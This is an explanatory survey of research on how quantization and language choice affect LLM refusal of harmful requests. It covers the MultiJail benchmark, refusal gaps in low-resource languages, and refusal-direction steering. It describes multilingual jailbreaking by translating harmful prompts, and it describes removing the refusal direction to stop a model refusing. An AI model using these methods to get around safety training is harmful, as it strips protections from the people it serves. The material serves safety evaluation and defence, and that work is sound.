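# Quantization and safety behavior in non-English languages

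## Quantization, refusal and how each is measured

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with its input to produce text. Quantization means storing those numbers in fewer bits, by rounding each to one of a small set of values, so that the model takes less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Refusal means declining a harmful request, which developers train chat models to do before release. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command, and that people assume the copy still refuses what the original refused. Since safety training and safety tests have both concentrated on English, that assumption has less support for someone who types in Korean or Bengali.

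### Rounding

Developers normally release a model with 16 bits per weight, the format used as "full precision" in the experiments below. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) calculate that at this size the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, take up 350 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor they mention can hold. At 4 bits per weight, they would need a little under 90 gigabytes.

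The simplest way to get there takes the largest weight in a group, ignoring its sign, and divides it by the largest whole number that the bit width allows. The result is the step. Every weight then becomes a whole number of steps, and the computer multiplies back by the step when it runs the model. For N bits, Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the usual formula as

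step = largest absolute weight / (2^(N−1) − 1)

so the divisor is 127 at 8 bits, 7 at 4 bits and 1 at 2 bits. Take a group of three weights, 0.70, −0.33 and 0.04:

| Original weight | 8 bits (step 0.0055) | 4 bits (step 0.1) | 2 bits (step 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −0.331 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.00 | 0 |

At 8 bits the weights barely change. At 4 bits the smallest one rounds to zero, and at 2 bits all but the largest do. The largest weight sets the step, so it never rounds to zero, and the smaller weights that share its step lose accuracy. For this reason most methods split the weights into groups of 32, 64 or 128 and give each group its own step. Storing the steps also takes space, so a "4-bit" build (one particular quantized copy of a model) rarely has exactly 4 bits per weight. Kaya's builds have 4.50 bits per weight with groups of 64 and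 5.00 with groups of 32.

Model quality can fall far more between 3 and 2 bits than between 4 and 3. A common measure of quality is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. *AWP* (2025), a paper on a competing rounding method, reports perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, under two of the methods described below. With GPTQ, perplexity was 9.95 at 4 bits, 12.54 at 3 bits and about 2,000 at 2 bits. With AWQ, it was 6.64, 8.14 and about 30,000. A model with perplexity in the thousands writes noise in any language, so its replies to harmful requests are not useful for measuring refusal.

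### The methods

Plain rounding treats all weights alike. Better methods identify the weights whose rounding errors matter, and several do this by running a small sample of text, called calibration text, through the model before rounding.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) quantizes a model layer by layer. It records the inputs X that reach a layer when calibration text passes through the model, then searches for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to the original by minimizing ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the original weights. It rounds one column of weights at a time, measures the error, and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel part of it.

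AWQ protects the small minority of weights whose rounding does the most damage. In OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, Lin and colleagues found that plain rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. When they spared the 1% of weight channels that carry the largest signals, perplexity rose only to 11.39. Mixing number formats inside a model is slow on real hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching input by the same factor. In the example above, doubling 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1 at 4 bits, and halving that gives 0.05. This reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.01. AWQ uses the calibration text only to measure the average size of the signal in each channel, which Lin and colleagues say makes it less prone than GPTQ to overfitting that text.

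Both methods leave the activations alone. These are the numbers that pass between the layers while the model reads and writes, and unlike the weights they change with every input. Among the other methods in common use, LLM.int8(), FP8 and SmoothQuant round them too, while bitsandbytes NF4 and the GGUF formats round only the weights:

- bitsandbytes NF4 stores weights in 4 bits on an uneven grid, with the values packed more closely near zero, where most weights lie.
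- LLM.int8() uses 8-bit whole numbers for weights and activations, and keeps a few activation dimensions with extreme values in higher precision.
- FP8 uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, whose spacing is finer for small values than for large ones.
- SmoothQuant also brings weights and activations down to 8-bit whole numbers, but fixes the steps for the activations in advance.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal bit width; Kaya measured 5.00 bits per weight for it, and 8.51 for the 8-bit Q8_0.

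| Method | Weights | Activations | Calibration text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 4 bits, sometimes fewer | not rounded | yes |
| AWQ | 4 bits | not rounded | yes |
| NF4 | 4 bits | not rounded | no |
| LLM.int8() | 8 bits | 8 bits | no |
| FP8 | 8 bits | 8 bits | no, when the steps are dynamic |
| SmoothQuant | 8 bits | 8 bits | yes |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | about 5 bits | not rounded | optional |

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) classifies LLM.int8() and FP8 as dynamic methods, which set the quantization steps for activations from each input as it arrives. It classifies the other methods tested as static. For GGUF, calibration text can be used to compute llama.cpp's importance matrix, a record of the weights that should be rounded more accurately.

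A quantized model uses the same rounded weights for every language, but the effect of rounding can depend on the language of the input and of the calibration text. If the calibration text is in English, the quantization method may protect the weights that English relies on, which is one suspected cause of larger losses in other languages.

### Refusal and the labels for replies

A chat model learns in two stages. It first picks up languages by learning to continue text from an enormous multilingual collection, mostly web pages. Developers then train it on examples and human ratings that reward declining harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that the second stage has mostly happened in English, so a model can be fluent in a language in which nobody has taught it what to refuse. Measurements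 support this by showing a refusal gap, which is how much less often a model refuses harmful requests in a given language than in English.

Kaya, drawing on earlier work, describes refusal as concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply (a token is a word or piece of a word). A reply that opens by declining usually goes on declining, so a rounding error that changes an early token can change whether the model refuses. Kaya tested how often this happens in 8-bit copies of three small chat models, which ought to be harmless because their likelihoods on ordinary text had hardly changed. The requests were in English, and each reply was made to start with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which puts many replies near the boundary between complying and refusing. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's token for token, and the verdict on the reply changed for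 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. Yet the overall rate of harmful replies shifted by about one point or less in each model, with intervals that included zero. A single reply that flips from refusal to compliance is therefore weak evidence about quantization, and a shift in the rate over hundreds of requests is much better evidence if it exceeds what an 8-bit copy also produces.

Turning replies into rates requires labels. Deng and colleagues use three:

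- **Safe**: the reply contains nothing harmful, or declines.
- **Unsafe**: the reply contains harmful content or directly answers the harmful request. This is harmful compliance.
- **Invalid**: the reply is incoherent, or has nothing to do with the request.

The share of a model's replies labeled safe is slightly higher than its refusal rate, since harmless answers that don't decline also count as safe. Deng and colleagues machine-translated each reply into English and had GPT-4 label it. On a preliminary set of requests in 30 languages, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Al Hakim and colleagues use almost the same definitions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and average over three runs. Agreement was lower in Kaya's English experiment, where the kappa between judge and human labels ranged from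 0.50 to 0.60. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labeled 21.1% of replies harmful, while human raters labeled 38.3% harmful.

Many English safety tests instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply. The classifiers behind it usually have only two outcomes, harmful and not harmful, which makes the rate unreliable when a model's output is incoherent. Al Hakim and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct produced only irrelevant or meaningless text after quantization with SmoothQuant, probably because of sudden spikes in the model's activations. On Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful English requests with two-way classifiers, this build's attack success rate was 100%, which made it look like the most dangerous model in the study. On MultiJail, where the judge could also label replies invalid, the same build had no unsafe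 replies and 99.8% invalid replies in English.

### MultiJail

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail from 315 harmful requests in English. Fifteen come from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and the other 300 are the opening sentences of dialogues Anthropic collected from people trying to provoke harmful replies. Native speakers translated all the requests into nine languages, and a second group checked a random sample against a target pass rate of 97%. The full set has 3,150 prompts, 315 in each of ten languages. Testers can send the prompts alone or after an English jailbreak instruction; Al Hakim and colleagues send them alone.

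The nine languages fall into three tiers by their share of CommonCrawl, the public archive of web pages used to train most language models. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource, with shares above 1%. Arabic, Korean and Thai are medium-resource, with shares between 0.1% and 1%. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low-resource, with shares below 0.1%.

Other benchmarks classify languages by resource level differently. *Minionese* (2026), which translates 385 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart of each into 18 languages, uses four tiers. It places Korean and Arabic in the "mid-high" tier and Swahili in the second-lowest, with Hindi and Turkish. A finding about "low-resource languages" therefore depends on which classification the study used.

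A language's resource tier also doesn't determine its script. Chinese is high-resource but does not use the Latin alphabet, while Swahili and everyday written Javanese are low-resource and do. Bengali is the only language in MultiJail's lowest tier that is usually written in a non-Latin script, so the set has few languages that can help separate the effect of limited training text from the effect of script.

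### How text becomes tokens

The script matters because a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Developers typically build this vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a large sample of text. Common English words end up as single entries. Strings that were rare in the sample are not merged, so the tokenizer has to spell them out from smaller pieces, sometimes individual bytes.

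This procedure splits text in many non-Latin scripts into more tokens for two reasons. These scripts were rarer in the sample, so fewer of their words became entries, and their characters take more bytes. In the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Thai or Bengali character three. The English word "water" is five bytes and usually one token. The Bengali word for water, পানি, has four characters and twelve bytes, so in the worst case it becomes twelve tokens. Developers can reduce this number by including more Bengali text when they build the vocabulary, and the number of extra tokens varies considerably between models.

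When words are split into more tokens, the model makes more predictions per sentence, and rounding error can change the chosen token at each one. Token count also affects measurement, because evaluators usually cap reply length in tokens. With a cap of 128, Kaya's judge and human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that hit the cap and on 12.9% of those that ended before it, largely because replies that had begun to comply were cut off before the harmful content appeared. The same cap cuts off a Bengali reply after fewer words than an English one, so this kind of error should be worse in languages that need more tokens per word.

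### Excess loss, and what a falling safe share can hide

Quantization may lower the safe share everywhere, English included. To ask whether it lowers it further in another language, one subtracts the English fall from the fall in that language, in the same build:

excess loss = (safe share at full precision − safe share when quantized) in the language − (safe share at full precision − safe share when quantized) in English

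Al Hakim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after GPTQ quantization. The safe share fell 4.6 points in English, from 83.3% to 78.7%, and 8.4 points in Korean, from 15.2% to 6.9%. The excess loss for Korean is therefore 3.8 points.

The fall in the Korean safe share does not show that quantization increased harmful compliance. The unsafe share also fell, from 26.3% to 20.5%, while the invalid share rose from 58.1% to 72.2%. Quantization made this model worse at Korean but, by the judge's labels, no more likely to give harmful help. The size of the fall in the safe share is also uncertain, because that share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at full precision.

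Excess loss has other weaknesses. A language that starts at 15% cannot fall by more than 15 points, so excess loss understates the damage where refusal was already poor. Korean lost more than half of its safe replies, while English lost about one in eighteen. Excess loss is also misleading for the broken Gemma build, whose safe share fell to zero in both languages, from 92.9% in English and 50.9% in Korean. This gives Korean an excess loss of minus 42 points, which makes quantization look less harmful in Korean than in English. Excess loss can only be interpreted alongside the starting level and the unsafe and invalid shares, preferably with a capability control as well, which tests whether the model can still handle ordinary tasks in the same language.

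## Refusal in lower-resource languages before quantization

Two 2023 studies found that chat models often refused harmful requests in English but answered the same requests in lower-resource languages. Deng and colleagues used MultiJail, and Yong, Menghini and Bach sent translated harmful requests to GPT-4, before anyone had looked for this gap in quantized models. Later studies found that models also gave more irrelevant replies outside English, and that both problems persisted after safety training in several languages. All of these studies counted replies, so they showed how often refusal failed but not why.

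### The size of the gap in open models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusal across 23 languages in three open chat models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped the languages using MultiJail's CommonCrawl thresholds, with ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Each language has 572 harmful test requests and 500 harmless instructions, translated from English with Google Translate.

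The test includes harmless instructions because a model that handles a language badly may refuse anything it can't understand, which would look like safety if all the requests were harmful. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused about 10% of harmless requests even in low-resource languages. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused.

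| Language | Tier | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Japanese | high | 80.8 / 0.8 | 89.7 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 0.6 |
| Greek | medium | 76.6 / 5.2 | 94.4 / 0.4 | 75.2 / 0.4 |
| Arabic | medium | 82.5 / 1.0 | 93.5 / 2.8 | 79.7 / 1.8 |
| Korean | medium | 77.3 / 1.4 | 88.3 / 1.6 | 50.5 / 0.0 |
| Swahili | low | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
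| Burmese | low | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| Amharic | low | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Yoruba | low | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

The gap depends heavily on the model. Gemma's refusal gap was 3.5 points in Greek and 43 points in Burmese. Qwen's was 7 points in Arabic and 85 in Amharic. Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language. That rate was 36 points lower than in English and lower than in every medium-resource language except Korean. Script does not reliably predict the gap. Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet and have some of the largest gaps, while Gemma refused nearly as often in Greek, Arabic and Thai as in English.

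Qwen refused more harmful requests in Yoruba than in any other low-resource language, but it also refused 39.8% of the harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

These rates are probably a little too high. GPT-4o-mini labeled the replies, and human reviewers agreed with 92.5% of its labels on 600 replies in low-resource languages. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had counted a reply as a refusal and the human had not. A larger uncertainty is that the labels have no category for invalid replies. These may be common for Llama in Korean, where Al Hakim and colleagues' judge labeled more than half of the same model's replies invalid at full precision.

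The same worry is more serious for the lowest tier, judging by results on Global-MMLU, the closest thing to a capability control in the study. Global-MMLU is a translated set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The unmodified models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, which means they could barely answer exam questions in these languages.

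Results for a newer model show a similar spread. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, report attack success rates for Qwen3-8B on MultiJail before any additional training:

| Language | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Thai | 9.5 |
| Vietnamese | 10.5 |
| Arabic | 12.7 |
| Korean | 13.3 |
| Italian | 14.0 |
| Javanese | 19.7 |
| Bengali | 22.2 |
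| Swahili | 94.9 |

The average over all ten languages was 21.7%, which implies that English and Chinese averaged about 10%. Thai, a medium-resource language with its own script, did about as well.

Swahili's attack success rate is far from those of the other two low-resource languages and is hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on safe responses in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Attack success fell to 2.5% in Thai and 5.7% in Korean, neither of which was in the training data, but it stayed at 96.2% in Swahili and rose to 35.9% in Javanese. The safety training may not have carried over to Swahili, or many of the Swahili replies may have been incoherent and the judge may have scored them as successful attacks.

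### A direction that marks harmfulness

A reply that isn't a refusal could mean that nothing inside the model distinguished the request from a harmless one. It could also mean that the model's activations did carry that distinction, and that it had no effect on the reply. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues looked at the activations at the last token of each prompt, where the model has read the whole request and has not yet started to answer. The activation at a given layer is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They proceeded as follows:

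1. Average the activations over harmful requests (μ_H) and, separately, over harmless requests (μ_N).
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one: v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖. This is the harmfulness direction.
3. Score any new request x by how far its activation h(x) lies along that direction: s(x) = h(x)·v. This number is the projection, or harmfulness score.

Arditi and colleagues introduced the method for refusal in 2024. They called the result the refusal direction because removing it made models stop refusing harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Papers use both names for much the same calculation.

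Aziz and colleagues computed v from the ten high-resource languages together. To check that it affects behavior, they removed it from the activations at every token, replacing h with h − v(v·h), and counted refusals again. In the middle layers, this cut refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

They then used the same v, derived without data from the medium- and low-resource languages, to score requests in those languages. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even in the weakest low-resource cases, including several in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

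One likely reason the score still separates harmful from harmless prompts is that models represent much of a text's meaning in a form that languages share, as several interpretability studies have found. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even though the scores of harmful prompts fall in low-resource languages, as long as they stay above those of harmless prompts.

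A model can separate harmful from harmless requests in a language and still refuse fewer harmful ones than it does in English. Suppose it starts to refuse at a score of about 6. In English, harmful requests score around 9 and harmless ones around 2. In Khmer, harmful requests score around 5 and harmless ones around 1. The scores separate the two kinds of Khmer request perfectly (an AUC of 1), but the harmful ones score too low to trigger a refusal. Real models have no single cutoff, but in all three models harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource tier than in the high-resource tier.

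### Adding the direction back

If low scores are the problem, raising them should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues added λv to the activations, with λ from 0 to 3, and refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages recovered. Refusal peaked at a larger λ in these languages than in high-resource ones, as expected from the downward shift.

Adding the direction v for every request would also make the model refuse harmless ones, so they built a classifier that uses the activations along ten related directions to decide, for each request, whether to add v or remove it. They set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Across the six low-resource languages and three models, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Llama improved only with the target-language examples. The gap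 between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 26.6 to 19.0 points with high-resource data alone, but rose to 41.5 when the examples were added.

Gemma and Qwen still failed to refuse some harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had labeled 93.7% of these requests harmless. In Qwen, it had labeled 67.8% of them harmful, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. The clearest example is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier labeled 83.6% of harmful requests correctly, but the model still did not refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests after the method added the direction. For these, raising the score was not enough, and something later in the model also failed.

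A second dataset, IndoSafety, depends less on machine translation because native speakers wrote or edited its harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The unmodified models refused between 6.0% and 16.2% of these requests, and the classifier-guided method raised the refusal rate to between 60.4% and 88.7%.

### Recognition or action

The earlier explanation, that models don't recognize harm in lower-resource languages, appears in a 2025 paper by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, who built PolyRefuse, the dataset that Aziz and colleagues extended. Wang's team found that a refusal direction from one safety-trained language worked in others. A correct refusal direction does not help if the model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and they attributed the remaining failures to the two kinds of request lying close together in the model's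 representations of non-English text.

The AUC results count against the strong version of this view, in which the activations hold no information about harm. They count less against a weaker version, in which the model recognizes harm less strongly, because a lower harmfulness score can itself be described as weaker recognition. Aziz and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures. The steering results don't settle the matter either, because adding the direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. A refusal after the addition shows that the model can still refuse in that language, but not whether it had recognized the harm.

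The harmful requests behind the AUC figures come from collections of attack prompts and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the two sets differ in style and subject as well as in harm. A direction computed from them may pick up some of those other differences, and the AUC figures may partly reflect them. The checks on MultiJail and IndoSafety only partly address this, because they replaced the harmful requests but kept the harmless ones from Alpaca. With at most one example per class from the new language, Gemma's best classifiers still reached balanced accuracies of 0.933 and 0.902, where 0.5 is chance, and Llama's reached 0.765 and 0.713.

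In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) noted that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova counts every non-refusal as compliance, so these figures too may include some nonsensical replies.

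The English direction worked in Belarusian almost as it does in English. Removing it raised compliance to 99.8%, and adding it lowered compliance to about 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding it had a partial effect, and compliance fell only to 41% and 43%. Removing it is harder to judge there, because compliance was already near its ceiling. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

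Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Compliance in Bashkir rose from 87.9% to 97.7%. That increase is under ten points, but the most it could have risen was 12.1 points. It rose by about 81% of that, so by this measure the English direction has a large effect.

Transfer to English varied by language. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from 4.9% to 93%, but removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no consistent effect even on their own languages. Harmful and harmless requests were also much less distinct in these languages than in English. Ivanova measured this with the silhouette score, which reflects how much closer points lie to their own group than to the other group, with 1 as the cleanest separation. The score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046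 for Bashkir.

These results are compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues, because two groups of points can lie close together overall and still be separable along one direction, and because a direction computed from high-resource languages can work better for Bashkir than one computed from Bashkir itself. Ivanova's study suggests that the shared direction weakens as refusal weakens, but it covers only one model and three languages. She does not speak those three languages and checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

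Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, disagree more sharply with the finding that harm stays readable. They tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each language, they measured the average difference between harmful and harmless requests along the English direction, as a percentage of the English difference. In most cases it was less than 10%. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Amharic in Llama was at −7%, meaning harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. Rewording the requests to fit the local culture made little difference at the layer they report in detail.

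A negative figure for Amharic in Llama is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that every low-resource language was well above chance, but differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Oppong and colleagues' main figures come from layer 16 in every model and use a direction computed from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues read Llama at layer 10 and pooled ten languages. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction matched the English one best at layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30, where she had extracted the English direction. Oppong and colleagues also used different requests, taken from Do-Not-Answer. Until someone runs both measurements on the same prompts and layers, the safest reading is that the harm signal is present but weaker in many low-resource languages, and that how much it affects the reply varies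 with the model.

### Which requests fail in commercial models

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent all ten language versions of MultiJail to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including smaller ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations, and collected ten replies per request, about 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 scored the replies, and only 0.7% were invalid or missing, so incoherence matters much less in these models than in the small open models.

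An overall attack success rate mixes several causes: a weak model, a hard request, a difficult language or a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that model j replies safely to request i in language L is

P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

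where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ_j, the model's general safety, and δ_jL, how much that changes in the language;
- β_i, how hard the request is to refuse in English;
- γ_L, how much harder the language makes every request;
- τ_iL, how much harder this particular request is in this particular language than the other terms predict;
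- α_i, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, γ, τ and δ are fixed at zero. For a request with β = 0, at the study's average θ of 0.92 and average α of 2.63, the predicted chance of a safe reply in English is 92%. If τ is 0.58 in another language, with δ and γ at zero, it falls to 71%.

γ and τ are hard to tell apart. If models refuse less in Bengali, the difference could be fitted as an effect of the language (γ) or as separate effects for hundreds of individual requests (τ). Zhang and colleagues chose as reference requests the 40 whose difficulty changed least between languages, kept their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other requests have no special gap in any language. This reduced the correlation between γ and τ to 0.08, from 0.94 with a standard method of choosing the reference requests.

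Zhang and colleagues' full statistical model predicted safe replies with an AUC of 0.940 on replies held out at random. The AUC was 0.888 without τ, and 0.896 for a simple lookup of how often each request succeeded in each language. Using only the average rate for each language gave 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. For these models, the language of a request is a poor predictor of whether the reply will be safe; the request and the model answering it matter far more. When an entire language was held out, the full statistical model still averaged 0.875.

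Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Mistranslations did cause some of the most extreme values, because they can remove the harm from a request, and a helpful answer then makes the language look unsafe. Among the 50 highest values of τ, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, including "hot-wire a car" translated as "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found noticeable problems or worse in 11%, well above MultiJail's target rate.

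The English originals also have flaws. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that answers such a request counts as unsafe if the judge follows the benchmark's premise that the requests are harmful.

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. For Grok, attack success was 35.2% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Incomprehension doesn't explain this gap, because the rates moved by less than one point when Zhang and colleagues removed the replies in which Grok had failed to understand the language. They suggest that MultiJail's prompts, written in English to get around English safeguards, may work best in English, or that safety filters may react more readily to low-resource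 text. They tested neither explanation. GPT models mostly followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Refusal was also less stable outside English when requests were repeated. In Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, a larger share of requests were refused on some attempts and got a harmful answer on others, while English had the fewest such cases. A single reply per request is therefore a noisier measure in those languages. If rounding errors from quantization change any outcomes, they would be expected to do so on these borderline requests.

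## The 2024 study that found larger losses in non-Latin scripts

The studies above measured refusal in models at full precision. The claim that quantization degrades models more in some languages than in others comes mainly from *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), by Marchisio, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere. They concluded that the losses are largest in languages with non-Latin scripts.

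*The Low-Resource Double Bind* (Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker, 2021) partly motivated the 2024 study. The "double bind" is that scarce training data and scarce computing power tend to occur in the same places. Ahia and colleagues grouped 22 languages by how much text was available and found that a gigabyte of mobile data tended to cost a larger share of monthly income where there was less text. If the double bind holds, the people whose languages a model handles worst are also the most likely to depend on a compressed copy of it.

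### Design

The study covered four models:

| Model | Weights | Quantized builds | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 103 billion | 8-bit weights; 8-bit weights and activations, with and without SmoothQuant; 4-bit GPTQ with a step per group of weights; 4-bit with a step per column | 10 |
| Command R | 35 billion | 8-bit weights; 8-bit weights and activations; 4-bit GPTQ | 10 |
| Aya 23 | 35 billion | LLM.int8(); NF4 | up to 23 |
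| Aya 23 | 8 billion | LLM.int8(); NF4 | up to 23 |

GPTQ and SmoothQuant used 128 samples of calibration text, all in English. The models tested are now dated. Cohere has deprecated the March 2024 version of Command R and the April 2024 version of Command R+ (*Announcing Major Command Deprecations*, 2025), and has since released Command A+, which covers 48 languages.

Marchisio and colleagues measured quality in three ways: automatic benchmarks, model judges and human raters. The main benchmarks were:

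- mMMLU, more than 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions that they machine-translated from English;
- MGSM, school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing;
- FLORES, translation into and out of English, scored by overlap with a reference translation;
- Language Confusion, the share of replies that stay in the language the user wanted;
- Belebele, a reading comprehension test, which they ran only on the Aya models.

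The study reports relative changes, so its figures are not comparable with excess loss, which is calculated from percentage-point differences. For example, Command R solved an average of 49.8% of the mathematics problems across five non-English languages at full precision and 43.3% after 4-bit GPTQ. The study reports this 6.5-point fall as −13.1%.

The human raters judged only Command R+, in French, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and English. For each prompt, a native speaker saw one reply from the full-precision model and one from a quantized build, in shuffled order, and said which was better. The prompts included 150 from an internal Cohere set, written to be harder than public benchmarks, and 150 easier ones from the public Aya Dolly-200 set. GPT-4 and a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) compared the same pairs in the four non-English languages.

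### Losses by script

The study's summary reports a loss of 0.7% for Latin-script languages and 1.9% for the others in the 103-billion-weight model. Those figures come from the crudest build, which used 4 bits and a single step per column. With GPTQ and smaller groups, which is much closer to what people use, the losses were 0.4% and 0.7%. Each figure below averages mMMLU, FLORES and Language Confusion over five Latin-script languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) or four others (Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese).

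| Build | Latin script (%) | Other scripts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+, 8-bit weights | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Command R+, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Command R+, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Command R+, 4-bit, step per column | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Command R, 8-bit weights | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Command R, 8-bit weights and activations | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Command R, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.4 | −1.5 |

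The script gap is mostly a 4-bit effect, and it is larger in the smaller Command model. In the 8-billion-weight Aya model at 4 bits, the losses were 3.0% and 3.7%.

Individual languages often don't follow the pattern. In the column-wise build, Korean lost 2.9% and Chinese 2.3%, but Arabic lost 1.0%, less than Italian at 1.2%. With GPTQ, Command R+ lost the most in Portuguese. On Belebele, the larger Aya model at 4 bits lost the most in Vietnamese (8.8%), which uses the Latin alphabet, and the least of the 21 non-English languages in Chinese (3.0%).

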